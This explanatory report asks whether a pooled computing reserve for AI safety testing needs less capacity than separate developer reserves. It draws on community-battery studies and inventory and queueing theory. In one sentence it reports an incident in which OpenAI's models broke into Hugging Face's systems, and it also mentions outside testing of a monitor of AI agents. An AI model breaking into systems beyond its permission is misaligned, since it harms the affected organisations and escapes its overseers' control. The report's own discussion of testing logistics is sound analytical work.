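# Whether a shared reserve for AI safety testing needs less capacity than separate reserves

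## What is a safety-testing reserve, and why might sharing one save capacity?

A safety-testing reserve is computing capacity that an AI developer keeps available for checking whether its models are dangerous. Suppose two developers each need 100 units of capacity for these checks, but in different weeks. Separate reserves would total 200 units, while a shared reserve would need only 100, because the developers would never use it at the same time. Sharing saves nothing if both test in the same week, because the shared reserve would then also need 200 units.

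A shared reserve is usually compared to a neighbourhood battery, which can be smaller than the household batteries it replaces combined, because households do not all draw their highest power at once. Whether sharing would save capacity in AI safety testing is an open question. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, have no known shared testing reserve, so any estimate of the saving has to combine measurements from other systems, probability theory and whatever developers disclose about their testing.

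### Evaluations, red-teaming and test campaigns

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully so that its developer can find and fix the weakness. The two overlap in practice. For example, one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September, uses automated attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attempts the attacker is allowed. A larger *n* makes the test stricter but uses more computing, so a developer partly chooses how much testing capacity it needs.

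A test campaign is all the evaluations and red-teaming that one model goes through over a limited period, usually before release. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. It reports tests in seven areas, including catastrophic risks, cyberattack skills, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, and general capability. Some of the tests on chemical and biological risks need human participants, whom a pool of computers would not supply, so the rest of this report covers only the part of a campaign that runs on machines.

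### Who runs the tests, and on whose computers

Developers do most safety testing themselves; Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations in-house. Outside evaluators do some of the rest, and part of their work is now formally required. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to ensure that independent outsiders conduct evaluations. An Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit.

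These outsiders have typically reached the model through an API, an interface that passes their requests to the developer's own machines, so an outside test still uses the developer's computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the resulting problems: very low limits on the number of requests, servers that time out on large and slow models, and companies that substitute a weaker version of the model when their systems are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. Some of these problems look like scarce capacity, although a low limit can also be a matter of policy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that wider access could strain companies' "internal capacity", which may mean staff as well as machines.

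A few evaluators have worked on site. Charnock and colleagues describe how one person from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The visitors could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Extra chips alone would not have solved either problem.

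Governments also test AI models. In the United States, a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this work. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, which presumably means machines under government control. The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described concern about the centre's independence because its staff were reporting informally to the White House. Independence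 matters for any plan in which a government body would look after competitors' models.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Developers take part voluntarily, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August 2026 that the government had not announced a plan to make testing mandatory.

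### Headroom, service standards and correlation

A separate reserve is testing capacity that one developer holds for itself, while a pooled reserve is capacity that several developers can draw on. Either kind can consist of dedicated machines or a guaranteed claim on part of a larger computing cluster.

Real demand rarely drops to zero between campaigns. Suppose each of two developers uses 20 units in an ordinary week and 100 units in one week out of ten, when it prepares a release. Average demand is then 28 units per developer. To cover its busy weeks, a developer must hold 100 units. The 72 units above the average are its headroom, the capacity held to cover peaks.

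The headroom a reserve needs depends on its service standard, the largest accepted chance that demand exceeds capacity. If the standard is 1% of weeks, a developer on its own still needs 100 units, because anything less would fall short in 10% of weeks. Two separate reserves therefore need 200 units in total. The capacity a shared reserve needs also depends on correlation, which measures how closely the two demands rise and fall together on a scale from -1 to 1.

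| How the busy weeks fall | Correlation | Weeks when both are busy | Pooled capacity that meets the 1% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | -0.11 | 0% | 120 units |
| Independently of each other | 0 | 1% | 120 units |
| Sometimes together | 0.22 | 3% | 200 units |
| Always together | 1 | 10% | 200 units |

With independent demands, the pool saves 80 units out of 200, partly by allowing a rare shortage. In one week out of a hundred, the two developers need 200 units but the pool has only 120, whereas the separate reserves in this example never run short. A standard stricter than 1% would eliminate the saving, as would a fairly modest correlation of 0.22. The required capacity jumps straight from 120 to 200 only because the example has two members and two levels of demand, but stricter standards and higher correlation generally reduce the saving.

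Engineers call this technique statistical multiplexing, which means serving several variable demands from one capacity that is smaller than the sum of their peaks. *Application of the Theory of Probability To Telephone Trunking Problems* (1927), from Bell Labs, begins with the point that a telephone network built for the highest possible demand would leave much of its equipment idle most of the time. Enough lines between New York and San Francisco to prevent every delay would have made calls prohibitively expensive. A later system, time-assignment speech interpolation, gave callers on costly overseas cables a channel only while they were speaking. Its first links were in service in mid-1960, according to *Statistical Multiplexing*, a message on an internet history mailing list. Data networks then applied the same principle to computer terminals. The line carried data from whichever terminals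 had something to send, instead of reserving a time slot for each one. The term was in print by 1972, when *Communications Processor Theory*, a Canadian report, cited a paper by W. W. Chu on "statistical multiplexers".

### Savings that do not come from averaging peaks

Developers can save money or machines by cooperating for reasons unrelated to the timing of their demand, and it is easy to mistake those savings for an effect of pooling.

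Economies of scale lower the price of each unit, but not the number of units. One data centre with 200 units may cost less than two with 100 each, because the owner buys in bulk and needs only one operations team. This saving doesn't depend on developers testing at different times, and a developer can get much of it by renting from a large cloud company, without sharing with a rival.

Avoiding duplicate tests reduces the demand for testing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists less redundant work as one benefit of exchanging safety methods and evaluation metrics. If a developer and a government institute run an identical test on the same model, one run might be enough, and the developer could shrink its reserve even without a shared one. The savings are limited because developers running the same test on different models each need their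 own result. A second run by someone else can also be worth doing. Felstead argues for joint testing partly because it catches blind spots peculiar to one laboratory.

In the opening example, suppose that dropping duplicate tests cuts each developer's need from 100 units to 80. Separate reserves then total 160 units instead of 200 before any pooling, and pooling cuts the total from 160 to 80. Attributing the whole drop from 200 to 80 to pooling would overstate its effect by half. The claim is that a shared reserve needs less capacity because it averages developers' peaks in demand, so evidence for it has to hold the price of computing and the number of tests fixed.

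### Computing time does not keep

The battery comparison is limited because computing time cannot be stored. A household can charge its battery at noon and use the energy in the evening. A hundred chips can provide 16,800 chip-hours in a week, but if they stand idle, those hours are lost and the chips can still provide only 16,800 the next week. A battery's size is measured both by the energy it can hold, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and by the rate at which it can deliver that energy, in kilowatts (kW). A testing reserve resembles generating capacity, in kW, more than stored energy, in kWh. Findings about how many kilowatt-hours a neighbourhood saves by sharing a battery therefore do not carry over directly, and findings about peak power are a closer guide.

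A developer can use its reserved chips for model training or customer requests between testing campaigns, provided that it can interrupt this work when a campaign begins. A company that does this well already evens out its own varied demands for chips, so it has less to gain from sharing a reserve with others.

A developer also cannot easily build up a stock of test results ahead of time. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, but the results in the model's card come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. Tests on earlier snapshots can give warning of problems, but they do not establish how the finished model will behave, so much of the testing has to wait until shortly before release.

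Letting tests wait is the closest substitute for storing capacity. A campaign that needs 100 chips for one week can run on 50 chips for two weeks, as long as its parts do not all have to run at once. It uses the same number of chip-hours, but its peak demand is half as high. Telephone engineers made this distinction in the 1920s, between calls that they connected on a "no-delay basis" and calls that could queue.

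Letting tests wait, however, reduces the capacity that separate reserves need as well as the capacity a pool needs. If the developers who each average 28 units a week could let their tests wait indefinitely, each would need slightly more than 28 units, and two separate reserves would total little more than 56. A pool would also need a little more than 56, so it would clear a backlog sooner but save almost no capacity. Pooling saves the most capacity when tests are urgent, so the case for it depends as much on release deadlines as on the volume of testing.

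### What has to be true for a pool to work

Sharing a reserve saves capacity only if the members' demands do not all peak together. Chance overlaps are tolerable, as the example with independent demands shows. A common shock, which raises every developer's demand at the same time, is a greater danger. It could be a newly discovered attack that works on most models or a legal deadline that applies to the whole industry.

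The capacity must also be fungible, meaning that it can serve any member's work equally well. A neighbourhood battery can power any house on the street, but a spare chip at one AI company is useless to a competitor that cannot run its model there or will not hand over an unreleased model. Most outside testing now goes through the developer's own machines, so handing a model to another company would be a change from current practice.

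Finally, members have to contribute what they promise and report their needs truthfully. Felstead includes shared computing for safety work among the ways that laboratories could cooperate, but the same companies compete for customers and have reasons for strategic withholding, which means keeping capacity, models or information from a pool for their own benefit. A small pool is especially vulnerable to this because it lacks the spare capacity that separate reserves would contain. If 40 of the 120 pooled units in the example are missing, the remaining 80 cannot cover even one developer's busy week. With independent demands, the pool then runs short in 19% of weeks instead of 1%.

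## How much smaller is a shared battery than many household ones?

Published estimates of the capacity saved by sharing a battery range from about 10% to more than 90%. Most of that variation comes from differences in what the battery has to do, and some from how researchers set up the comparison. All the estimates come from calculations or simulations, often using electricity readings from real homes. None comes from comparing a real street that has a shared battery with one that has household batteries.

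### Peaks average out, but daily routines do not

One of the largest savings comes from a 2021 New Zealand study, in which Jason Mair, Kiti Suomalainen, David Eyers and Michael Jack used minute-by-minute demand from 20 households to calculate how much battery capacity two services would need. In load smoothing, the battery keeps the power drawn from the grid close to its average by charging when demand is low and discharging when it is high. In peak shaving, the battery supplies power only when demand passes a set limit. Treating the houses as a group cut the capacity needed per house by 50% for load smoothing and by 90% for peak shaving.

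Cosmos quotes Jack's example of peak shaving with a limit of 3 kW per house. Twenty houses with separate batteries would need 6 kWh each, or 120 kWh in total, while one shared battery would need only 7 kWh. An oven, a kettle and a heater running together can easily push one house past 3 kW, but twenty houses exceed their combined limit of 60 kW only if many of them do this at once.

Load smoothing benefits less from sharing because households follow similar routines. Most use little power at night and more in the evening, so combining 20 households does not flatten the evening rise. Suppose, as a simplification, that each house needs 6 kWh of storage for the ordinary evening rise and another 6 kWh for its own irregular spikes. In a large group the spikes nearly cancel out but the evening rise remains, so load smoothing needs about 6 kWh per house instead of 12. If the limit for peak shaving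 is above the ordinary evening level, a house on its own needs storage only for its spikes, and the group needs almost none. Lowering the limit towards average demand would make peak shaving more like load smoothing and reduce the saving from sharing.

In Jack's example, the separate batteries, 120 kWh in all, keep every house below 3 kW, while the shared 7 kWh battery only keeps the total below 60 kW. The limit on the total is enough for a network company that wants to avoid replacing the cable to the whole street, but it would not protect the wiring of a single house.

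Peak shaving is the closer of the two services to a safety-testing reserve, because both cover occasional periods of unusually high demand. But the 90% figure measures stored energy, so it is not a forecast for testing.

### Storing solar power

Most other studies consider batteries that store surplus solar power for the evening. Neighbours who share a battery usually also share a grid connection, so one house's surplus can go straight to another without being stored. This direct sharing can account for much of the apparent reduction in battery size.

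Luthander, Lingfors and colleagues modelled 21 Swedish houses, 18 of them with solar panels, in *Self-consumption enhancement of residential photovoltaics with battery storage and electric vehicles*. To use 75% of their solar power locally, the houses needed 144 kWh of storage with separate batteries and 17 kWh with a shared one, a reduction of 88%. However, sharing the connection alone raised local use from 52% to 71%, so the shared battery had to add only 4 percentage points, compared with 23 for the separate batteries.

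Comparing the energy the batteries delivered is fairer than comparing only their size. The shared battery delivered 3,600 kWh in a year, or about 210 kWh for each kWh of capacity. The separate batteries delivered 18,600 kWh, or about 130 kWh for each kWh of capacity. Each kWh of shared capacity therefore delivered about 1.6 times as much energy, a real advantage, but much smaller than the eightfold difference in size suggests. Every solar house also received the same 8 kWh battery, and sizing each battery to its house might have lowered the total capacity of the separate batteries.

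Barbour, Parra and colleagues, in *Community Energy Storage*, worked on a much larger scale, using the electricity bills of 4,574 households in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They grouped neighbours along the road network into 200 communities of about 23 households each. The bills gave only monthly totals, so the researchers estimated demand every 15 minutes from the readings of 484 homes in Austin, Texas. They matched each Cambridge household with an Austin home that had similar monthly use, scaled that home's readings to fit the bill and varied them at random by up to 20%. They assumed that 40% of households had solar panels, and looked for the battery size that would save each household or community the most money.

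The best household batteries had a total capacity of 13.0 MWh, and the best community batteries had a total of 8.5 MWh, or 65% as much. In 39% of the communities, the best choice was no battery, because the neighbours' combined demand absorbed enough of the surplus.

These are the most profitable sizes, so they do not show how much capacity each arrangement needs to provide the same service. With less total capacity, the community batteries cut the electricity sent to the wider grid by 102 MWh over the simulated month, compared with 80 MWh for the household batteries. A comparison at equal performance would probably have shown a larger saving in capacity.

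The result also depends on cost assumptions. Barbour and colleagues assumed that maintenance and inverters, which connect a battery to the household supply, cost less per unit in larger systems. This encourages a community to buy a larger battery and makes household batteries below 4 kWh unprofitable. The 35% gap therefore reflects averaging, direct sharing between neighbours and prices, and the study does not separate these effects. The researchers also assumed an electricity price of $0.35 per kWh, well above the 2015 Massachusetts average of $0.19, to study a situation in which many people would buy batteries.

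A German study comes closer to isolating the effect of sharing. Waffenschmidt and Quernheim (2025), in *Battery Neighbourhood Storage for a Climate Protection Settlement*, simulated 36 planned houses, each with solar panels, a heat pump and an electric car. They measured performance where the whole settlement connects to the grid, so direct exchange between neighbours counted whether the houses shared a battery or had separate ones. A shared battery needed about half as much capacity as separate ones to cover 70% of the settlement's energy use with its own solar power.

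The saving depended on what used the power. With household appliances alone, the saving fell to about 25%, because the houses' daily patterns were more alike. With cars alone, it was larger than for the whole settlement. Each car charged only once every 2.8 days on average, so a household battery had to hold two to three days' worth of the car's energy to be useful. Across 36 houses, some cars charged every day, and the shared battery needed less than one day's worth per car. Sharing helps most when each member's demand is large but infrequent, as may be true of a developer that tests heavily only before a release.

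The gain also disappeared when the batteries were very small, because they stored too little energy for sharing to make a difference, or very large, because each house's battery could even out its daily variations on its own.

### Batteries that follow the same signal

The rules for operating a battery can change the saving even when the houses stay the same. In *On Optimal Battery Sizing for Households Participating in Demand-Side Management Schemes*, Pilz, Ellabban and Al-Fagih (2019) used readings from 54 solar homes in New South Wales, Australia. In their model, the price of electricity rises with the neighbourhood's total demand, and each household schedules its battery to lower its own bill. The best shared battery was 270 kWh, about 10% less than the separate household batteries combined, which implies a household total of roughly 300 kWh. The researchers then prohibited charging from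 the grid whenever a home expected more solar power than it needed. The best shared battery shrank to 90 kWh, about half of a household total of roughly 180 kWh.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the saving to averaging, since a group's combined demand is more likely than a single home's to coincide with sunshine. They do not explain why the saving differs so much between the two schemes. One likely reason is that batteries that can charge freely from the grid all store energy for the same expensive hours, which leaves less variation to average out. The shared batteries flattened the neighbourhood's daily peaks less than the household batteries did, so they did not fully replace them.

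| Comparison | What the battery is for | Household batteries | Shared battery | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand example in Cosmos, 20 homes | Keep demand below 3 kW per house | 120 kWh | 7 kWh | 94% |
| Luthander and colleagues, 21 homes | Use 75% of solar power locally | 144 kWh | 17 kWh | 88% |
| Waffenschmidt and Quernheim, 36 homes | Meet 70% of energy use from local solar | Varies with target | About half | About 50% |
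| Pilz and colleagues, 54 homes | Lower bills, with limits on grid charging | About 180 kWh | 90 kWh | About 50% |
| Barbour and colleagues, 200 groups | Save the most money | 13,000 kWh | 8,500 kWh | 35% |
| Pilz and colleagues, 54 homes | Lower bills, with free grid charging | About 300 kWh | 270 kWh | About 10% |

In one study, sharing a battery did not lower homes' bills. In *Optimal control of end-user energy storage*, van de Ven, Hegde and colleagues (2012) compared a group of homes that each had a 16 kWh battery with the same group sharing one battery of equal total capacity. All the homes paid the same hourly price, based on the Ontario market. That price largely determined when the batteries charged and discharged, so pooling them brought no benefit. The result was similar when the researchers shifted the homes' demand so that some used more power while others used less.

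A single home in the study saved nothing more with a battery larger than 16 kWh, so the separate batteries were already big enough and sharing had little left to improve. That made the study a hard test for pooling, but it still shows that varied demand is not enough if everyone has the same reason to use the reserve at the same time.

Scheduling household batteries from forecasts can also make their use more correlated than the households' own demand. It is hard to predict a day ahead when one household's demand will spike, so forecasts tend to be smoother than real demand. *Additive stacking for disaggregate electricity demand forecasting* (2020) reports that batteries scheduled from these smoother forecasts behave more alike.

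### When the whole street needs power at once

Adding more houses reduces the headroom needed per house for irregular demand, but not for the demand that the houses have in common. If the irregular demands are independent and similar in size, this headroom is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of houses, a rule that the next section derives. Sharing among 20 houses removes about 78% of it, and expanding to 100 houses raises that only to 90%. In the University of Otago's *Battery power*, Jack likewise describes one battery serving "tens of houses", not a whole city.

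Solar panels on the same street tend to generate power at the same times. Luthander and colleagues used one set of sunlight readings for all their houses because the houses were probably too close together for passing clouds to affect them very differently. *Molehills into mountains* (2020) shows the combined effect in a simulation of 261 households with solar panels and small batteries. Their total exports to the grid peaked at 611 kW in summer, higher than their peak demand of 565 kW. That export peak was nearly two thirds of the panels' combined rating of about 950 kW.

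A more varied group of users can share a smaller battery. *Virtual Energy Storage Sharing and Capacity Allocation* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a company that sells shares of a central battery to three types of user. One type has wind power, which produces more at night, and uses the most electricity around noon, as some businesses do. The other two have solar power and use the most in the morning and evening. Because some users often charge while others discharge, the company needs 42.5% to 54.3% less physical capacity than it sells. This saving comes from complementary demand, which a street of similar solar homes would not have.

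Weather can also raise demand in many homes at once. The New Zealand peaks came mostly in winter, when cold days strained the power lines, and a heat wave would do the same where many homes have air conditioning. Barbour and colleagues repeated their simulation with January sunshine to test a change in supply that affects all households together. The average yearly return on community batteries fell from 9.3% to 4.6%, while the return on household batteries fell only from 8.0% to 7.1%. The community batteries had closely matched the usual solar surplus, so much of their capacity now went unused.

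Electric cars could lose much of their averaging benefit if a cheap night-time tariff led all their owners to start charging at the same hour. In the German settlement, about 13 of the 36 cars charge on an average day. If each draws 11 kW, as in the study's worked example, 13 cars starting together need about 140 kW. Averaged over the day, the cars need less than 10 kW.

### Evidence from batteries in operation

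Australia's energy regulator counted 244 community batteries in early 2026, according to Energy-Storage.news' *ARENA marks 100th community battery installed, funds three new projects across Australia*. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA) funds many of them, and the consultancy enX collected operating data from some of the ARENA-funded ones in the second half of 2025. Its report, *ARENA Community Battery Portfolio* (2026), shows that they generally charge in the middle of the day and discharge in the evening. The daily routine that limits averaging within a street therefore also appears across batteries in different places.

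The enX data include no comparison with household batteries, so they cannot be used to confirm the predicted savings. ANU's *New research shows how batteries meet communities’ various energy needs* puts a typical community battery at about ten times the size of a household battery, but whether that saves capacity depends on how many homes it serves.

Operating records show that batteries break down, which the sizing studies leave out. In its first year of reported results, a battery run by the Yarra Energy Foundation in Melbourne was out of action 11% of the time, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia’s Yarra Energy Foundation analyses a year in the life*. One of the batteries in the enX data went offline 12 times in six months because of technical faults. When a shared battery breaks down, it affects every member at once instead of a single home.

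A second full-size shared battery could take over if the first failed. In the New Zealand example, this would raise the shared capacity from 7 kWh to 14 kWh, still far below the 120 kWh for separate household batteries. In the German settlement, where sharing halves the capacity needed, a full backup would use up the entire saving. Splitting the shared battery into several smaller units would require less spare capacity, but a moderate saving still leaves little room for any backup.

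Operators also have to act without knowing the future. Energy-Storage.news' *Riding the learning curve* reports that the Melbourne battery earned about half of what it could have made from buying and selling power with perfect foresight. Pilz and colleagues gave their model recorded demand and solar output in place of forecasts, so a real operator might need extra capacity to make up for forecasting errors.

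### What the comparisons hold fixed

The sizing studies assume the same members and electricity use whether the battery is shared or separate. In practice, people might use more power at peak times if a neighbour's share of the battery could cover it. The studies also usually give the battery a single purpose. *Optimal Sizing and Control of a Grid-Connected Battery* (Pocola, Robu and colleagues, 2025) instead considers a large commercial battery that can either serve a community or trade on the energy market. In its main example, 200 houses with a wind turbine rent 280 kWh of the battery's capacity, but the best amount depends on electricity tariffs and on what the owner could earn elsewhere.

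The households in some of these models try to pay as little as possible, but they are not business rivals. An AI developer, by contrast, might benefit if a competitor's safety tests, and therefore its next release, were delayed.

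## How much does pooling save in theory?

If demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the saving can be calculated from the variability of demand, the correlation between developers' demand and the service standard. But the formula can be badly wrong when a rare event makes every developer test at once, and such events can determine how large a pool has to be. The demand figures in the examples below are invented to illustrate how pooling works.

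### The square-root rule

Suppose *n* developers each need *m* units of capacity in an average week. Each developer's weekly demand has a standard deviation of *s*, a measure of how far it typically differs from the average, and the correlation between any two developers' demands is *r*.

A developer with a separate reserve needs *m* units for its average demand, plus headroom of *z* times *s*. The multiplier *z* expresses the service standard in standard deviations. Normal demand is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average in 1% of weeks, so a 1% standard means a *z* of 2.33. A 5% standard lowers *z* to 1.64, and a 0.1% standard raises it to 3.09. The separate reserves therefore total:

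n(m + zs)

In a pool, the averages add up to *nm*. The standard deviations do not simply add up, because one developer's busy week often falls in another's quiet week. Variances, which are squared standard deviations, do add up, along with a term for the correlation between each pair. Each developer contributes s², and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs contributes 2rs². The total variance is ns²(1 + (n − 1)r), and its square root is the pool's standard deviation. The pool therefore needs:

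nm + zs√(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

The *nm* term is the same in both formulas because pooling does not remove any tests. Only the headroom shrinks.

Suppose five developers each have an average demand of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 60, and must meet a 1% standard. Each separate reserve then needs about 240 units, of which 140 are headroom, and the five reserves total about 1,198 units.

| Correlation | Pool's headroom | Pool's total capacity | Saving |
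|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 312 units | 812 units | 32% |
| 0.5 | 541 units | 1,041 units | 13% |
| 1 | 698 units | 1,198 units | None |

The saving would be smaller if demand were steadier. With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 60, separate reserves would total 616 units and a pool of independent members would need 552, only 10% less.

The square-root rule comes from research on inventories. Eppen (1979), in *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, studied a seller that stocks goods at several locations before knowing what customers will want. If the locations have identical, uncorrelated demands and share one stock, the headroom and the cost of holding too much or too little both grow with the square root of the number of locations, so quadrupling the locations only doubles them.

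Adding members helps less when their demands are correlated. Dividing the pool's headroom by that of the separate reserves gives the share of headroom that remains:

√(r + (1 − r)/n)

As the number of members, *n*, grows, the second term approaches zero but the first stays the same, so the remaining share cannot fall below the square root of *r*.

| Members | Headroom left, r = 0 | Headroom left, r = 0.1 | Headroom left, r = 0.5 |
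|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 74% | 87% |
| 5 | 45% | 53% | 77% |
| 20 | 22% | 38% | 72% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 71% |
| No limit | 0% | 32% | 71% |

If their irregular demand is uncorrelated, 20 houses that share a battery can remove about 78% of the headroom they need for it, as the zero-correlation column shows. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a large pool much less attractive, because almost a third of the headroom remains. At that correlation, most of the possible saving comes from the first few members.

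The normal distribution is only an approximation. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 60, it implies impossible negative demand in almost 5% of weeks. The more serious problem is how it represents the busiest weeks.

### A low correlation can hide a shared peak

Demand for testing may behave more like a switch than a bell curve. Suppose that each of five developers needs 100 units in 20% of weeks and none in the rest. Under a 1% standard, each needs a separate reserve of 100 units, or 500 in total. If their busy weeks are independent, they overlap as follows:

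| Developers testing at once | Share of weeks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 41.0% |
| 2 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.64% |
| 5 | 0.03% |

A pool of 300 units runs short only when four or five developers test at once, which happens in 0.67% of weeks. The pool therefore meets the 1% standard with 40% less capacity than the separate reserves. The square-root rule gives a similar figure of 308 units.

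Now suppose a common shock makes all five developers need capacity at once in 2% of weeks. In the other weeks, each tests independently with a probability of 18.4% instead of 20%, so each is still busy in 20% of weeks overall. A developer looking only at its own records would see no change in how often it tests. But the pool now needs 500 units, the same as the separate reserves, because all five developers need capacity at once in more than 1% of weeks.

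The correlation between any two developers' demand is only about 0.08. If their demands were independent, both would be busy in 4% of weeks, but with the shock both are busy in 5.3%. Dividing the difference of 0.013 by the variance of one developer's on-off demand, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives 0.08. With that correlation, the square-root rule suggests a pool of about 340 units, which would be 160 units short in every shock week.

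Average correlation is misleading because it reflects all weeks, while the necessary pool size depends on the busiest few. If no developer tested in about a quarter of weeks, and they tested independently in the rest, the correlation would again be 0.08, but a pool of 400 units would be enough.

Aydın, Guler and Kayış (2012), in *A Copula Approach to Inventory Pooling Problems with Newsvendor Products*, use functions called copulas to describe how demands depend on each other separately from how each one varies. One type of copula links mainly high demands and another mainly low demands, even if both have the same overall measure of dependence. How often the members' busiest weeks coincide is therefore a more useful guide to sizing a pool than their average correlation.

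### Members of unequal size

If members' demands are independent but have different standard deviations, the pool's headroom is *z* times the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. Because of the squaring, the member with the largest standard deviation has a disproportionate effect on the headroom.

Suppose that one of the five developers has a standard deviation of 220 and the other four have 20 each. These add up to 300, as in the example with equal members, so separate reserves still need 698 units of headroom. The pool needs 520 units of headroom instead of 312, and if average demand is still 500 units, its total capacity is 1,020 instead of 812. It saves as little headroom as a pool of 1.8 equal members would. (Divide the square of the summed standard deviations, 90,000, by the sum of their squares, 50,000.)

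The large developer alone would need 512 units of headroom. The four small ones would need 186 in total if they had separate reserves, but they add only 8 units to the headroom a shared reserve needs because they can usually use the large developer's idle capacity.

With on-off demand, the largest campaign also sets a minimum size for the pool. If one developer needs 300 units in more than 1% of weeks, a pool of fewer than 300 units cannot meet the 1% standard, even if the other members need very little.

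### Heavy-tailed demand

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. One common form is a power law, in which the chance of demand exceeding *x* is proportional to 1/x^α. If α is 1.5, doubling *x* reduces that chance only by a factor of about 2.8. One developer's extreme week can then make up most of the total demand, and the other developers' ordinary weeks do little to offset it.

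Bimpikis and Markakis, in *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, derive how much pooling saves when demand follows a stable distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution and many heavy-tailed ones. The headroom of a pool with *n* independent members grows as n^(1/α), where a lower α means heavier tails. Separate reserves need n^((α − 1)/α) times as much headroom as the pool. For normal demand, α is 2, so this ratio is the square root of *n*.

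If each of the five developers still needs 140 units of headroom on its own, the pool's needs are:

| α | Separate headroom divided by pooled headroom | Pool's total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 2.24 | 812 units |
| 1.5 | 1.71 | 908 units |
| 1.2 | 1.31 | 1,034 units |
| Close to 1 | 1.00 | 1,198 units |

Real demand has a cap, since a developer can use only so many chips. Bimpikis and Markakis therefore simulated 50 locations with an α of 1.5, with and without a cap on demand. Without one, separate stocks cost 2.5 times as much as a shared stock, and the tightest cap raised that ratio to 3. The ratio would be 7 with normally distributed demand, so a cap restores only a little of the benefit.

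They also compared two demand distributions with the same average and variance. With 10 locations, separate stocks cost 2.8 times as much as a shared one when demand was exponential, but only 1.9 times as much when it was log-normal, which has a heavier tail. The standard deviation alone is therefore a poor guide to the saving. Their evidence for heavy tails comes from consumer goods such as books, films and shoes, so it does not show that demand for AI testing is heavy-tailed.

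If α is 1 or less, average demand is infinite in the model, and pooling can increase the capacity needed. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that for independent members with identical power-law demands of this kind, a pool needs more capacity than separate reserves at every service standard. Each member bears only part of any extreme demand but is exposed to every member's extremes. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) traces such findings to work by Eugene Fama in 1965.

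This extreme result does not apply to developers, because a ceiling on demand keeps the average finite. Chen and colleagues also prove that with a finite average, pooling cannot be worse at every standard, though it can still be worse at a very lax one. In the on-off example with independent demands, if shortages in 25% of weeks are acceptable, separate reserves could be zero, because each developer needs capacity in only 20% of weeks. A pool would need 200 units, because with 100 it would run short in 26% of weeks.

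### Many small jobs

The examples so far treat a developer's weekly demand as one block. A campaign may instead consist of many jobs that start at different times and each occupy one server (a group of chips that handles one job at a time). Telephone engineers faced the same problem with calls and lines, and the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang solved it in the early twentieth century.

The erlang is a unit of load. A load of 5 erlangs would keep five servers busy on average if the system accepted every job. The Erlang loss formula gives the chance that a new job finds all *c* servers busy when the load is *a* erlangs:

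B(c, a) = (a^c / c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^c/c!)

Here *c*! means 1 × 2 × … × *c*. The terms in the second bracket are proportional to the chances that 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *c* servers are busy. The formula divides the term for all *c* servers by the sum of all the terms. With two servers and a load of 1 erlang, it gives 0.5 ÷ 2.5, so the system turns away 20% of jobs.

Suppose five developers each have a load of 5 erlangs and can accept losing 1% of jobs. Montana State University's *Erlang B Traffic Table* shows that 10 servers can handle 4.46 erlangs at this loss rate, while 11 can handle 5.16. Each developer therefore needs 11 servers, or 55 in total. A shared pool handling their combined load of 25 erlangs needs 36, about 35% fewer. Its servers are busy about 69% of the time, compared with 45% for the separate groups.

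Smith and Whitt (1981), in *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, proved that merging two groups of servers does not increase the number of lost jobs if job lengths in both groups follow the same distribution. When the groups are separate, one can turn a job away while the other has an idle server.

The proof also assumes that new jobs arrive regardless of how busy the system is. That may be unrealistic for a few developers, who might wait for their current tests to finish before submitting more. Smith and Whitt note that it is easy to construct examples of this kind in which sharing does not help. The Erlang formula also assumes that jobs arrive independently, so, like the square-root rule, it does not account for a common shock.

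### Permission to wait

The loss formula assumes that a job disappears if no server is free, but a test can usually wait. The same university's tables include a companion formula for jobs that queue. For five loads of 5 erlangs, the tables give:

| Share of jobs that may have to wait | Five separate groups | One pool | Servers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 servers | 39 servers | 21 |
| 10% | 45 servers | 33 servers | 12 |
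| 20% | 40 servers | 31 servers | 9 |
| 40% | 35 servers | 29 servers | 6 |

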